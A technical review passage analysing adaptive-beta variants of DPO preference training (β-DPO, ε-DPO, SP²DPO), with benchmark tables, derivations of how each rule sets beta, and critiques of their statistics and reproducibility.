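Batch-level beta alone added 0.96 points at 410M, 0.73 at 1.4B and 3.68 at 2.8B. The filter alone, with beta fixed at 0.1, added 2.84 points at 410M and 1.91 at 2.8B. The filter therefore helped the smallest model more than the changing beta did, while the reverse was true for the largest. Wu and colleagues attribute this to capacity, arguing that a larger model can learn the best policy from unfiltered data while a smaller one needs cleaner data.

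The gains from setting beta per batch and from filtering are roughly additive. At 410M, the separate gains of 0.96 and 2.84 sum to 3.80, close to the 3.99 from using both. At 2.8B, 3.68 and 1.91 sum to 5.59, against 5.56 from using both. If the filter helped mainly by making beta more accurate, the combined gain should exceed the sum. Instead, the filter seems to help by removing pairs that hurt training, regardless of beta.

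These margins are small, and the win rates are single figures without error bars, although the paper's NeurIPS checklist has "yes" for the question about error bars. With 500 test prompts, for instance, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Gains of less than one point, such as those from beta alone in the two smaller models, could easily be noise.

On TL;DR the gap was much larger. As the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's outputs are, rose from 0 to 1, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries fell to 25%, while β-DPO's was 54% at temperature 1. β-DPO was the only method tested that stayed above 50% at all temperatures. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the filter, since they consider TL;DR the noisier dataset.

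They also replaced the bell-curve filter with three simpler ones that rank the pairs in a batch by gradient. The first drops the 20% with the largest gradients, the second the 20% with the smallest, and the third 10% from each end. Dropping the largest gradients worked best, which fits the worked example. Pairs with small gradients barely affect training, so removing them helps little. The model disagrees most with the label on pairs with large gradients, and Wu and colleagues think many of those labels are flipped. Batch-level beta improved the results with these filters too.

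The method has two settings, α and the share of data it filters out. Performance rose with α until it reached a value between 0.6 and 1.0, then declined. The search ran to 2.0, although the paper defines α as lying between 0 and 1. The main text describes the method as insensitive to the share of data filtered out, but the appendix reports the best results from discarding 30% of each batch for the 2.8B model and 50% for the 410M model, and recommends tuning the share for each application. The later comparison under matched tuning takes up how much of the gain comes from this search.

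### Batch-level against per-pair beta

Wu and colleagues tested whether beta should vary by batch or by pair. They replaced part of the HH dataset with high-gap pairs and compared both methods with ordinary DPO.

| Share of high-gap pairs | DPO | Batch-level beta | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.17 | 57.68 | 7.51 |
| 20% | 50.56 | 56.15 | 5.59 |
| 30% | 47.95 | 51.25 | 3.30 |
| 40% | 29.15 | 34.92 | 5.77 |

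Per-pair beta scored 49.18 at a 10% share, a point below DPO, and fell to 16.82 at 40%, 12 points below DPO. Wu and colleagues attribute this to outliers. A pair with an extreme margin gets an extreme beta, which causes an outsized update that makes the margin even more extreme. Their plot of M after training shows a wider spread under per-pair beta than under batch-level beta.

A more specific cause may be that the rule gives a negative beta to any pair whose M is more than 1/α below M₀. With α = 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2, that would be about a fifth of all pairs. A negative beta reverses the label's effect, so training lowers the pair's margin, which makes its beta more negative and the next update stronger. This loop would stretch the lower tail. More high-gap pairs widen the spread of margins, which puts more pairs in the loop. If the code prevents negative betas, these pairs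 would get a beta near zero and contribute little to the updates, so the model would never correct them.

Either way, the result counts against this per-pair rule but is only weak evidence against per-pair beta in general, because a rule with a floor, or one that doesn't depend on the model's changing margins, has no such loop.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the DPO baseline apparently used the default beta of 0.1 throughout, although the motivating experiment had shown that high-gap data needs a higher value. A fixed beta of 0.3 or 0.5 might have reduced DPO's drop from 48 to 29 between the 30% and 40% mixtures. With batch-level beta, the score still fell by 16 points over the same interval.

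### Larger models and other losses

Wu and colleagues next tested the method on instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using settings from the SimPO experiments, and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and loss | Length-controlled, fixed | Length-controlled, batch-level | Raw, fixed | Raw, batch-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 20.98 | 23.56 | 21.60 | 20.42 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 40.44 | 43.38 | 37.38 | 38.21 |
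| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 28.50 | 30.48 | 30.56 | 32.13 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 44.38 | 46.03 | 38.97 | 40.18 |

The length-controlled win rate rose in all four cases, by 1.65 to 2.94 points. On Mistral with DPO, the raw win rate fell by 1.18 points. With 805 prompts, a score near 40% has a sampling error of up to about 1.7 points, so any single result is weak evidence. The four gains together are more convincing, though they all come from the same group and the same recipe.

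In the SimPO rows, beta can't control the distance from a reference policy because SimPO doesn't have one. It only scales the difference in rewards inside the logistic loss, so any gain from varying it must come from reweighting pairs and batches. The same could be true of the gains with DPO.

On HH, the researchers added batch-level beta to three other losses, IPO, KTO and SPPO, and reported gains for each. KTO learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, and SPPO is a self-play method. IPO was the strongest of the three before the change and improved by a relative 17.9%. Its target margin is 1/(2β), so raising beta for batches with large margins lowers their target. Beta means such different things in these losses that the gains would be easier to explain if much of the benefit came from the filter.

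### Taking the margin from an outside reward model

The margin M comes from the model being trained and is zero for every pair at the first step. To test whether a better measure of the gap would help, Wu and colleagues replaced M with the difference between two scores from a separate reward model and changed nothing else in the algorithm. They tried PairRM, which compares two responses side by side, and ArmoRM, which is built on Llama-3-8B. All of these runs used SimPO on Llama-3-8B and were evaluated by length-controlled win rate.

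| Reward model | Fixed beta | Per-pair beta | Batch-level beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 44.70 | 43.84 | 45.65 |
| ArmoRM | 53.70 | 49.05 | 54.86 |

Compared with fixed beta, batch-level beta gained about one point with each reward model, while per-pair beta lost 0.9 points with PairRM and 4.7 with ArmoRM. Choosing better training pairs raised the score about eight times as much as setting beta per batch on those pairs. In the ArmoRM runs, the reward model also ranked the responses that went into the pairs, and the fixed-beta score was 9.3 points higher than the 44.38 of the original SimPO run.

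The failure of per-pair beta here cannot come from the loop described above, because a reward model's scores don't change as the policy trains. The cause may be scale. The rule uses the raw difference M − M₀, so the effect of α = 0.6 depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. A reward model whose scores differ by several units would produce negative or very large betas at a setting that is harmless for one whose scores differ by a tenth of a unit. Dividing the difference by σ_M, which the method already tracks, would remove this problem.

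### When beta turns negative

Like the per-pair rule, the batch-level rule can make beta negative, but it does so less often. This happens when the average M is more than 1/α below M₀, a gap of 1.67 at α = 0.6 and 1.0 at α = 1. A negative beta reverses the sign of the gradient, so gradient descent lowers Δ and the model learns to favour the rejected response. The reversed gradient is strongest on the pairs that the model ranks correctly by the widest margin.

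With a standard deviation of 2, such a batch would practically never occur if the average covers 64 pairs, and would occur in fewer than one group in a hundred if it covers 8. The risk grows with α. At α = 2, the top of the search range, an average only 0.5 below M₀ is enough to produce one.

Wu and colleagues specify no lower limit for beta in either the formula or the algorithm. The project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *A Novel Alignment Approach based on Information Fusion View*, lists only the filter ratio and the scaling factor as settings to change, and doesn't mention a lower limit. But one of the paper's experiments suggests that the code has one.

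In that experiment, Wu and colleagues held M₀ constant instead of updating it from the data. The win rates on HH were about 53.4, 54.0, 53.9, 55.6, 53.2 and 56.8 for M₀ = 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10, compared with 57.07 for the moving average. Every margin is zero at the start of training, so the printed formula gives a beta of β₀(1 − αM₀). At M₀ = 10, this is −0.5 for α = 0.6 and −0.1 for α = 0.2, the smallest α in their search. Starting with a negative beta would train the model to prefer the rejected responses, and the falling margins would push beta further down. Such a run could hardly beat ordinary DPO's 51.51 by about 5 points. The code must therefore differ from the printed formula, and the simplest possibility is that it sets a minimum value for beta.

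If that is right, the run with M₀ = 10 probably kept beta at its floor for most of training, so beta was in effect fixed and very small. If the filter uses the same M₀, its bell curve would be centred far above the margins of nearly all pairs. The pairs with the highest margins would then get the largest weights, and the filter would drop mostly pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. In that case, a small fixed beta plus a one-sided filter came within 0.3 points of the full method. This is an inference from one table, but anyone with the code could test it easily.

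### Gradients through beta

Beta depends on the batch's margins, which depend on the model's parameters, so differentiating the loss also differentiates beta unless the programmer treats beta as a constant. The two choices produce different parameter updates, and Wu and colleagues don't specify which they used.

If gradients do flow through beta, and M₀ counts as a constant, every pair in the batch gets an extra push on its margin of

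α·β₀²·A, where A is the batch average of σ(−βΔ)·Δ.

The extra push is in the same units as the gradient weight. For the three pairs that passed the filter in the example above, A is about 2.7 and the extra push is 0.016. Their ordinary weights are 0.0345, 0.0258 and 0.0186, so the extra push increases them by 47% to 87%. Every pair in the batch gets the same extra push, however well the model has already learned that pair, because raising any pair's margin raises beta, and a higher beta lowers the loss of every pair with a positive margin.

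The extra push can also lower the margin of a well-ranked pair. With two pairs at M = 2 and M = −2, and M₀ = 0, beta is 0.1. The badly ranked pair dominates A, which is −7.6, and the extra push is −0.046 on both pairs. The well-ranked pair's ordinary weight is only 0.012, so training would lower its margin overall. This happens because a smaller beta reduces the loss on the badly ranked pair, and the model can shrink beta by ranking the good pair less confidently. A reimplementation should explicitly treat beta as a constant, which avoids all of this and matches the description of beta as something the method calibrates before it computes the loss.

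### Which pairs count as the batch

The number of pairs used to set each beta also depends on the implementation. The README's example command uses 64 pairs per batch on four GPUs with two accumulation steps, so the code processes each batch in two halves and adds up the gradients before updating the model. If the 64 covers all four GPUs, each GPU handles 8 pairs at a time. Unless the code pools the margins across GPUs and halves, the batch-level beta is an average over 8 pairs, or 6 after filtering.

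By the earlier estimate, beta would vary by about 40% instead of 14%. Two teams using the same settings on different hardware would then train with different betas. A team with little memory would have to split its batches into very small pieces, so its method would get closer to the per-pair rule that failed in the mixture test. Results for a batch-level beta are therefore hard to reproduce without knowing how many pairs went into each average. A fixed beta avoids this problem because the DPO loss for one pair doesn't depend on the other pairs.

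### What the filter throws away

In one pass through HH's 160,800 training pairs, the filter excludes about 32,000 from the updates. The model still has to process those pairs because the filter uses their margins.

Most of the discarded pairs aren't extreme. If M follows a normal distribution, drawing 80% of a large batch with the bell-curve weights discards about 6% of the pairs at the centre, 19% of those one standard deviation away and 69% of those two standard deviations away. Because pairs near the centre are much more common, over half of the discarded pairs lie within 1.5 standard deviations of M₀. A hard cutoff at two standard deviations would remove every pair beyond that distance and discard fewer than 5% of pairs overall. Drawing a fixed share also discards the same proportion of pairs from a clean dataset as from a noisy one, although estimates of label noise differ widely between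 datasets.

### Large margins and poor pairs

Both halves of the method treat a large margin as a sign of a less useful pair. Wu and colleagues describe high-gap pairs as lower-quality data, which is fair for their synthetic pairs, where the rejected reply came from a weak model, but not for every dataset. *Direct Nash Optimization Beats Bigger Models with Better Data* compares a model trained on all of about 63,000 preference pairs with one trained on only the 42,000 or so with a large gap between the annotator's scores. The second model won 11.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 9.6% for the first, despite fewer training steps, so dropping the close pairs helped in this case.

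The two results measure the gap differently. An annotator's score gap describes the two responses, while the margin M describes how far the model has moved on them. M can be large because the chosen response is much better, the model has already learned the pair, or the responses are long, which leaves their log-probabilities more room to change. A small or negative M can come from a close call, a wrong label, or a useful pair that the model hasn't learned yet.

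## Adjusting beta for each pair during training

Wu and colleagues tried a per-pair rule that did worse than ordinary DPO, but a year later Lee and colleagues reported one that did better. Their method, ε-DPO, moves each pair's beta by only about 1% from a shared value, then resets the shared value to the average over the batch. The small steps keep beta positive and prevent the runaway updates that may have made the earlier rule do worse. Because the steps are so small, though, it is not certain that the differences between pairs produce the gain.

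### How the rule chooses a beta

The rule compares the current model with the models training might have produced at a slightly lower and a slightly higher beta. Training those models would take far too much computation, so ε-DPO estimates them from the logits of the current model and the reference policy. Logits are the raw scores a language model computes for every possible next token, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

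The estimate follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which is the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β). Dividing beta by a number λ raises that exponential to the power λ. The optimal policy at β/λ is therefore proportional to

π^λ · π_ref^(1−λ),

where π is the optimal policy at β. Powers of probabilities become multiples of logits, so with f for the current model's logits and f_ref for the reference policy's, the two estimates are:

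- at the lower beta, β/(1+ε): softmax of (1+ε)·f − ε·f_ref
- at the higher beta, β/(1−ε): softmax of (1−ε)·f + ε·f_ref

At the usual ε of 0.01, the first mixture amplifies the model's learned changes from the reference by 1%, and the second reduces them by 1%. The formula comes from earlier work by Liu and colleagues on adjusting a model's alignment strength after training.

One training step then runs as follows:

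1. Run the current model and the reference policy on both responses of every pair.
2. For each pair, compute the log-ratio z = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) three times, with the current model and with each of the two mixtures.
3. If z rises steadily from the higher beta through the current one to the lower one, give the pair β/(1+ε). If z falls steadily in that direction, give the pair β/(1−ε). Otherwise leave the pair at β.
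4. Compute the ordinary DPO loss with these betas and update the model.
5. Set the shared beta for the next step to the mean of the betas in the batch.

Step 3 chooses among three values, so no gradient flows through the choice. ε-DPO therefore avoids the question of how to differentiate beta, which complicates β-DPO.

Lee and colleagues found that the extra arithmetic took 0.0008 seconds per step for a Mistral model and 0.0006 for a Llama model, less than 0.01% of the training time. Ordinary DPO can run the reference policy once, before training, and save a single log-probability per response, but the mixtures require the reference policy's logits for the whole vocabulary at every position. With Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and responses of 300 tokens, saving those logits for 60,000 pairs in a 16-bit format would take around 9 terabytes. Lee and colleagues suggest saving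 the logits in advance to reduce the overhead of the reference policy, but most users would probably find it easier to keep the reference policy loaded.

### Two approximations

The formula for the mixtures holds for the optimal policy at the current beta, but ε-DPO applies it to the current policy throughout training. This approximation is weakest at the start. Before the first update, the model and the reference are identical, so both mixtures equal the current model, and neither z nor beta changes. For some time afterwards, the model is far from any optimum. With one label per pair, the optimum may not exist at a finite margin, and the shared beta changes at every step, so the policy never settles at the optimum for any particular beta.

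The other approximation is in the normalisation. The exact policy at β/λ rescales the probabilities of whole responses by one constant per prompt, which, like Z(x), is impossible to compute. ε-DPO therefore rescales the next-token probabilities at each position separately. Each position adds its own correction, so the error grows with the length of the response and with the distance between the model and the reference. These corrections affect which pairs get a lower beta.

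### What the comparison measures

Because ε is small, a first-order calculation shows what step 3 does. At one position in a response, the mixture with weight λ gives a token the log-probability

λ·log π + (1−λ)·log π_ref − log(normaliser).

Its derivative with respect to λ, taken at λ = 1, is log(π/π_ref) for that token minus the average of log(π/π_ref) over all possible next tokens, weighted by the current model's probabilities. That average is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. Let K(y) be the sum of these divergences along a response y. Adding up the positions and subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one gives

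dz/dλ = Δ − [K(y_w) − K(y_l)].

A larger λ means a lower beta, so ε-DPO lowers a pair's beta when

Δ > K(y_w) − K(y_l)

and raises it when the inequality is reversed.

If the model sampled the next token at each position of a response, log(π/π_ref) would rise on average by the KL divergence at that position. K(y) is the total of these expected increases over the response. The rule compares how far log(π/π_ref) exceeds K(y) for the chosen response with how far it does so for the rejected one.

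The pair from the first section has Δ = 12 and β = 0.1. If K is 6 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one, the threshold is 2. Δ is above the threshold, so the pair gets the lower beta, 0.099. If the chosen response were much longer and its K were 18, the threshold would be 14, and the same Δ would get the higher beta, 0.101.

The K terms come entirely from the second approximation. With exact normalisation, the constant drops out of the log-ratio, and dz/dλ is Δ. The rule would then lower beta for every pair the model has moved in the labelled direction and raise it for every pair moved the other way. The token-by-token version differs mainly in that it depends on response length. K is summed over positions, so a pair whose chosen response is much longer than its rejected one needs a larger margin before its beta falls.

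### Two percent within a batch, threefold over a run

At ε = 0.01, the highest beta in a batch is about 2% above the lowest (1.01/0.99), which can hardly change what a pair contributes. The gradient weight of a pair at Δ = 0 is proportional to beta, so it changes by 1% in either direction. The pair in the example is near the peak of the weight curve, where lowering beta by 1% changes the weight by less than 0.1%. By comparison, the ordinary σ(−βΔ) factor makes the weights in a batch differ several-fold, and the per-pair betas in *SP²DPO* span a factor of ten.

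The shared beta can move much further because the changes from step 5 compound over training steps. In the main experiments, β starts at 0.01, and one pass through the data takes about 470 training steps with batches of 128 pairs. The table shows the shared beta at the end of such a run for three hypothetical splits, each held constant throughout.

| Pairs that lower beta | Pairs that raise beta | Shared beta after 470 steps |
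|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0105 |
| 62% | 38% | 0.0034 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0010 |

The middle row roughly matches a value that Lee and colleagues measured in runs on HH. They averaged the direction of the per-pair steps, counting +1 for a step one way, −1 for a step the other way and 0 for no change, and got 0.245 at the default settings. If positive values mean a lower beta, which fits their finding that the policy moves away from the reference faster at a larger ε, beta falls to about a third of its starting value. If they mean a higher beta, it roughly triples. Either way, the change over the run is much larger than the 2% spread within a batch.

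The first-order rule also predicts that beta will fall. Training raises Δ on most pairs, so more of them lower beta. A lower beta means a larger stopping margin, which lets Δ grow further. Only the K terms and the pairs the model gets wrong counteract this.

When beta falls from 0.01 to 0.0034, the stopping margin for a reward gap of 1 rises from 100 to about 290. With Adam, a drift this slow acts mainly through σ(−βΔ). A pair at Δ = 100 counts 54% as much as a pair at Δ = 0 when β = 0.01, and 83% as much when β = 0.0034. Pairs that the model has already learned therefore keep pushing it away from the reference. The learning rate decays towards zero over the same run, so the lowest betas apply to the smallest steps, which softens the effect.

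ε-DPO may therefore act largely as a beta schedule whose speed depends on the data. The paper's abstract credits "instance-level adaptive KL penalty control" for the gains, and the conclusion describes the criterion as free of batch-level statistics. The test on each pair is indeed independent of the others, but the shared beta is a batch mean. None of the reported ablations separates the two effects, for example by holding the shared beta at its starting value while letting the pairs vary around it, or by giving every pair in a batch the shared value.

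The main runs used 16 GPUs, so each GPU handled about 8 pairs per step. If the code doesn't average the shared beta across GPUs, each GPU's beta changes separately, and by the end of the run a typical one would be about 7% away from the average by chance alone. Pairs on different GPUs would then differ more in beta than pairs that the rule treats in opposite ways.

### Results on chat benchmarks

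The main experiments start from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote several answers to the UltraFeedback prompts, and the reward model PairRM ranked those answers to build the preference pairs, so the data differ from the original GPT-4 ratings. Lee and colleagues kept the starting beta at 0.01, searched over the learning rate and ε, and found that an ε of 0.01 worked best for both models.

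The table shows their scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On both, a judge model compares each answer with a baseline's, and Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts. The scores for the other methods come from earlier papers. TR-DPO is a variant that moves the reference policy towards the current model during training, and its row shows the version that does so gradually.

| Method | Mistral, length-controlled | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama-3, length-controlled | Llama-3, raw | Llama-3, Arena-Hard |
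|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1 | 12.6 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 16.3 | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 21.0 | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 |
| β-DPO | – | – | 43.4 | 38.2 | – |
| TR-DPO | – | – | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| ε-DPO | 35.6 | 17.2 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

ε-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 8.8 points higher than DPO's with Mistral and 6.1 points higher with Llama-3. Both gains are well above the sampling error and two to three times the gains Wu and colleagues reported for β-DPO on comparable models.

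ε-DPO's results were more mixed on the other measures. With Mistral, it beat DPO by only 0.9 points on Arena-Hard, which is within the noise for 500 prompts, and scored 3.8 points below SimPO. Its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate was also lower than SimPO's, at 29.6% against 34.8%. With Llama-3, TR-DPO had a higher raw win rate than ε-DPO.

A test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is probably a better guide to what a new user would see, because Lee and colleagues reused each method's best settings from Llama-3 without searching again. ε-DPO still led DPO, but by less than one percentage point on both the length-controlled win rate (42.5% to 41.6%) and Arena-Hard (67.5% to 66.8%). SimPO, which had been close behind on Llama-3, fell to 32.4% on the length-controlled win rate.

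Lee and colleagues also ran the models on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama-3 scored 68.7% before preference training, 49.8% after DPO and 40.3% after ε-DPO, the lowest of the ten trained models in the comparison. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, Llama-3's score rose from 51.7% to 60.6% with ε-DPO and to 59.0% with DPO. Mistral's GSM8K score fell much less with ε-DPO, from 40.5% to 38.0%. Lee and colleagues describe such changes as typical of this family of methods, and most of the other methods do lower Llama-3's GSM8K score. But ε-DPO lowered it by 9.5 points more than DPO, as one would expect if the falling beta let the policy move further from its starting point.

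### How the size of ε matters

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3 with several values of ε and saved checkpoints at every fifth of the epoch. With a larger ε, the KL divergence and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose faster, but the score at the first checkpoints tended to be lower. They suspect this is because the early policy is too far from the optimum for the mixtures to be accurate. They also estimated an upper bound on ε, which settled near 0.008 after the first fifth of the epoch, close to 0.01, the best value in their search.

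ε plays two roles, and a separate experiment on HH gave each role its own value. One value, ε_c, sets the mixtures that the rule compares. The other, ε_s, sets how far a pair's beta moves. The model was Gemma-2-2B with a starting beta of 0.05, and PairRM judged its answers against the dataset's chosen replies. The table below adds an estimate of the final shared beta. It assumes 470 steps, the measured average direction throughout, no unchanged pairs, and positive directions that lower beta. A longer run would lower all the estimates but keep their order.

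| ε_c | ε_s | Average direction | Estimated final beta | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | – | – | 0.050 | 75.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.073 | 0.037 | 76.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.244 | 0.029 | 78.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.245 | 0.017 | 79.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.353 | 0.010 | 74.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.240 | 0.006 | 77.4 |

Going down the table, the win rate rises as the estimated final beta falls, peaks near a beta of 0.017 and then declines. A schedule would produce the same pattern. The run with ε_c = 0.02 doesn't fit, since it scored below plain DPO while a run that probably ended at a lower beta scored 77.4%. Lee and colleagues attribute the low score to the larger ε_c itself, arguing that a mixture further from the current model is a worse estimate and leads to more wrong decisions. These results call for caution because two versions of the paper give different figures for the ε_c =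 0.02 run (74.2% and 52.4%), every figure seems to come from a single run, and neighbouring rows mostly differ by one to three points.

The average direction in the table is odd in another way. According to the first-order calculation, the sign of Δ − [K(y_w) − K(y_l)] decides which way a pair's beta moves, and ε doesn't appear in it. A second-order term does create a band in which z is not monotonic and the pair stays at β. The band covers pairs for which

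|Δ − [K(y_w) − K(y_l)]| < (ε/2) · |V(y_w) − V(y_l)|,

where V(y) is the variance of log(π/π_ref) over next tokens, added up along the response. For the worked example, V is roughly 12 and 8, so the band at ε = 0.01 reaches only 0.02 either side of the threshold. Almost no pair should fall inside it, and a larger ε should make it slightly wider.

Lee and colleagues measured the reverse. Both raises and cuts became more frequent as ε grew, and the average direction rose almost fivefold as ε_c went from 0.005 to 0.02. Rounding error is a possible cause. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, logits between 16 and 32 can only take values 0.125 apart. If the code mixes logits in that format, rounding would usually erase 1% of a difference of 1 between the two models, and many pairs would look non-monotonic only because of rounding. A larger ε_c would then work partly by making the change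 large enough to survive rounding. This is a guess, but someone with the code could check it by repeating the comparison in 32-bit precision.

### Win rate against KL divergence

A method can raise its win rate by moving further from the reference policy, so Lee and colleagues also plotted win rate against KL divergence on HH. They trained Gemma-2-2B with DPO, ε-DPO and two versions of TR-DPO at starting betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, with ε fixed at 0.01. The reference policy was Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned on the chosen replies. They averaged the KL divergence over the reference policy's responses, whereas the KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived averages over the trained model's responses.

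The best ε-DPO run had a higher win rate than the best DPO run. Both versions of TR-DPO moved further from the reference than DPO and ε-DPO did, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL divergence.

This is better evidence than a win rate alone, but the comparison with DPO uses four betas, none of them between 0.01 and 0.05. By the estimate above, an ε-DPO run that starts at 0.05 spends much of its time in that range, so a fixed beta of 0.02 or 0.03 might have narrowed ε-DPO's lead. ε-DPO would still be more convenient if it finds a good beta from a poor starting point, but that advantage is about tuning rather than about individual pairs.

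### Which pairs should get the higher beta

ε-DPO and β-DPO give opposite answers to this question. β-DPO raises beta for pairs with large margins, while ε-DPO tends to raise it for pairs with small or negative margins, which Lee and colleagues call confusing. To support their reading, they took models trained with DPO at several betas and compared the margins of pairs in the two groups. The pairs that would get a higher beta had smaller margins.

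The first-order formula almost guarantees this result. Since the rule raises beta when Δ falls below a threshold, the pairs given a higher beta will have smaller margins on any dataset unless length differences outweigh this effect. The plot confirms that the two methods differ, but it can't show which one is right.

Lee and colleagues also argue that the margin is a poor guide to a pair's quality. In one example from HH, a user who loves Bessie Smith's music asks about her background. The chosen reply offers a greeting and some Wikipedia links, while the rejected one tells her life story at length. They consider the label close to flipped. The margin is still 88.0, so β-DPO would raise beta because it treats the pair as easy, while ε-DPO lowers it.

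The example supports their point that a model can become confident about a doubtful label, although this label is debatable rather than clearly wrong. The rejected biography appears largely invented, including the birth name Huldah Marie Smith, but an annotator could reasonably have preferred the links. The choice of beta also makes no practical difference here. If 88.0 is Δ, the gradient weight at β = 0.1 is about 0.000015, roughly 1/3,000 of its value at the start of training. If 88.0 is the scaled margin, the weight is even smaller.

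An example at the other extreme matters more because its gradient is large. A user asks how to make baguettes at home. The rejected reply recommends "this guide" but doesn't include one. The chosen reply gives a bad recipe that boils flour and water and leaves out yeast. The margin is −43.2, so the model has moved strongly towards the rejected reply. ε-DPO raises beta by 1%, which strengthens the correction by about 1%. β-DPO's per-pair formula would cut beta, and with α = 0.6 it would make beta negative unless the average margin were also well below zero. A negative beta would push the model further towards the rejected reply.

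These examples also show the length effect from the first-order formula. In the baguette pair, the chosen reply is about seven times as long as the rejected one. In another pair, about sore gums and missing teeth, ε-DPO raises beta even though the margin is 30.4, and the chosen reply is three times as long as the rejected one. In the Bessie Smith pair, where beta falls, the rejected reply is longer. Lee and colleagues picked these pairs as extremes, so the pairs are weak evidence about typical cases, but the pattern suggests that the rule's measure of confusion partly reflects a difference in length.

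Kruzhilov's noise argument implies that noisier pairs should get a lower beta. In principle this supports β-DPO's direction, because a pair that stays confusing after training is more likely than average to have a noisy label. ε-DPO gives such a pair a slightly stronger push. That helps if the pair is hard but correctly labelled, as the baguette pair arguably is, but the log-ratio test can't distinguish it from a mislabelled pair, because the test depends only on how the two models score the responses.

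Lee and colleagues suggest that β-DPO's per-pair version failed because it relied on the margin. Its large steps, which could even reverse beta's sign, are at least as likely a cause. With steps of 1%, even a rule that adjusted beta in the wrong direction for every pair would do little direct damage. So one method's success and the other's failure don't show which pairs should get the higher beta.

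## Setting beta for each pair in advance from quality or confidence

β-DPO and ε-DPO both judge a pair by the scores of the model in training. Other researchers get their evidence from outside. Before training starts, they ask a panel of language models, a group of people or a separately trained network how strong or trustworthy each preference is. They then turn the answer into a strength that stays with the pair for the whole run.

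### How SP²DPO rates a pair

He and colleagues use three commercial models as annotators: Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash. Each annotator reads the prompt and both responses, sees which response the dataset prefers, and returns three values:

- the category of the main difference, which is safety, factuality, instruction-following, reasoning, helpfulness or style, with the earlier category winning if several apply
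- the magnitude of the difference, from 0 to 1
- the annotator's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the difference is real and the dataset's preference is right

The category serves only for later auditing. The other two values set beta:

β_i = 0.03 + 0.27 · (magnitude × confidence).

Beta therefore runs from 0.03 to 0.3. He and colleagues don't ask the annotators for a beta directly, because that would mix a judgement about two texts with a decision about optimization.

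Each annotator rates every pair under three sets of instructions. The conservative version tells the annotator to act as a dataset auditor and give low confidence whenever the preference is debatable. Under the utility version, the annotator judges how much a model could learn from the pair and whether slightly improving the rejected response would reverse the preference. Under the comparator version, the annotator judges only the relative difference between the two responses. All three versions tell the annotator not to count length as a merit.

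He and colleagues combine the nine ratings by taking the median of each annotator's three products, converting it to a beta, and averaging the three betas. The median limits the effect of a single outlying product. If one annotator's products are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90, the median gives a beta of 0.046, while the mean would give 0.121.

### Two pairs, from rating to gradient

Suppose one pair's combined rating has a magnitude of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, and another's has a magnitude of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.5. The table shows how these values determine each pair's gradient weight.

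| | Clear pair | Doubtful pair |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude × confidence | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Beta | 0.2244 | 0.0705 |
| Gradient weight at Δ = 0 | 0.112 | 0.035 |
| Gradient weight at Δ = 20 | 0.0025 | 0.0138 |

At the first step the weight is β/2, so the clear pair has 3.2 times the weight of the doubtful one. Two pairs from UltraFeedback show a similar spread. In the first, a user asks where to find a turkey vulture to ride. The chosen reply advises against it and the rejected one recommends national parks, and beta is 0.257. In the second, a user asks for a picture of a dog, both replies suggest an image search, and beta is 0.059.

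The clear pair has the larger gradient only at first. If both margins grow together, the gradients are equal at Δ ≈ 9.5, and at Δ = 20 the doubtful pair's is 5.5 times as large. He et al. describe a low beta as minimal enforcement for a weak or uncertain gap, but this is true only early in training.

### How much the annotator and the prompt matter

He and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models on schedules from every combination of one annotator and one prompt, which gave nine runs per model. The table shows each model's worst and best length-controlled win rates across those runs, and its win rate when trained with the combined ratings.

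| Trained model | Lowest of nine | Highest of nine | All ratings combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.25 (Qwen-Max, comparator) | 7.55 (GPT-5-mini, utility) | 6.82 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.20 (GPT-5-mini, conservative) | 42.15 (Qwen-Max, comparator) | 41.02 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.98 (Gemini, conservative) | 31.23 (Gemini, comparator) | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.75 (Qwen-Max, conservative) | 33.13 (Qwen-Max, comparator) | 34.19 |

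On Mistral, changing only the wording of Gemini's instructions moved the score by more than ten points. The other eight Mistral runs scored between 28.5 and 31.2, so the schedule behind the outlier probably had some specific flaw. Elsewhere the differences are one to three points, close to what sampling error and a single training run per setting could produce.

No combination of annotator and prompt is reliably good. Qwen-Max with the comparator prompt gave the best single-annotator schedule for Gemma and the worst for Qwen3. He and colleagues therefore recommend the combined ratings as a default. I compared the combined schedule with the average of the nine single-annotator runs. It scored 0.3 points higher on Qwen3 and 1.6 higher on Llama, and matched the average on Gemma. Combining the ratings mostly protects against a bad choice of annotator, and it did not reliably outperform a tuned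 fixed beta.

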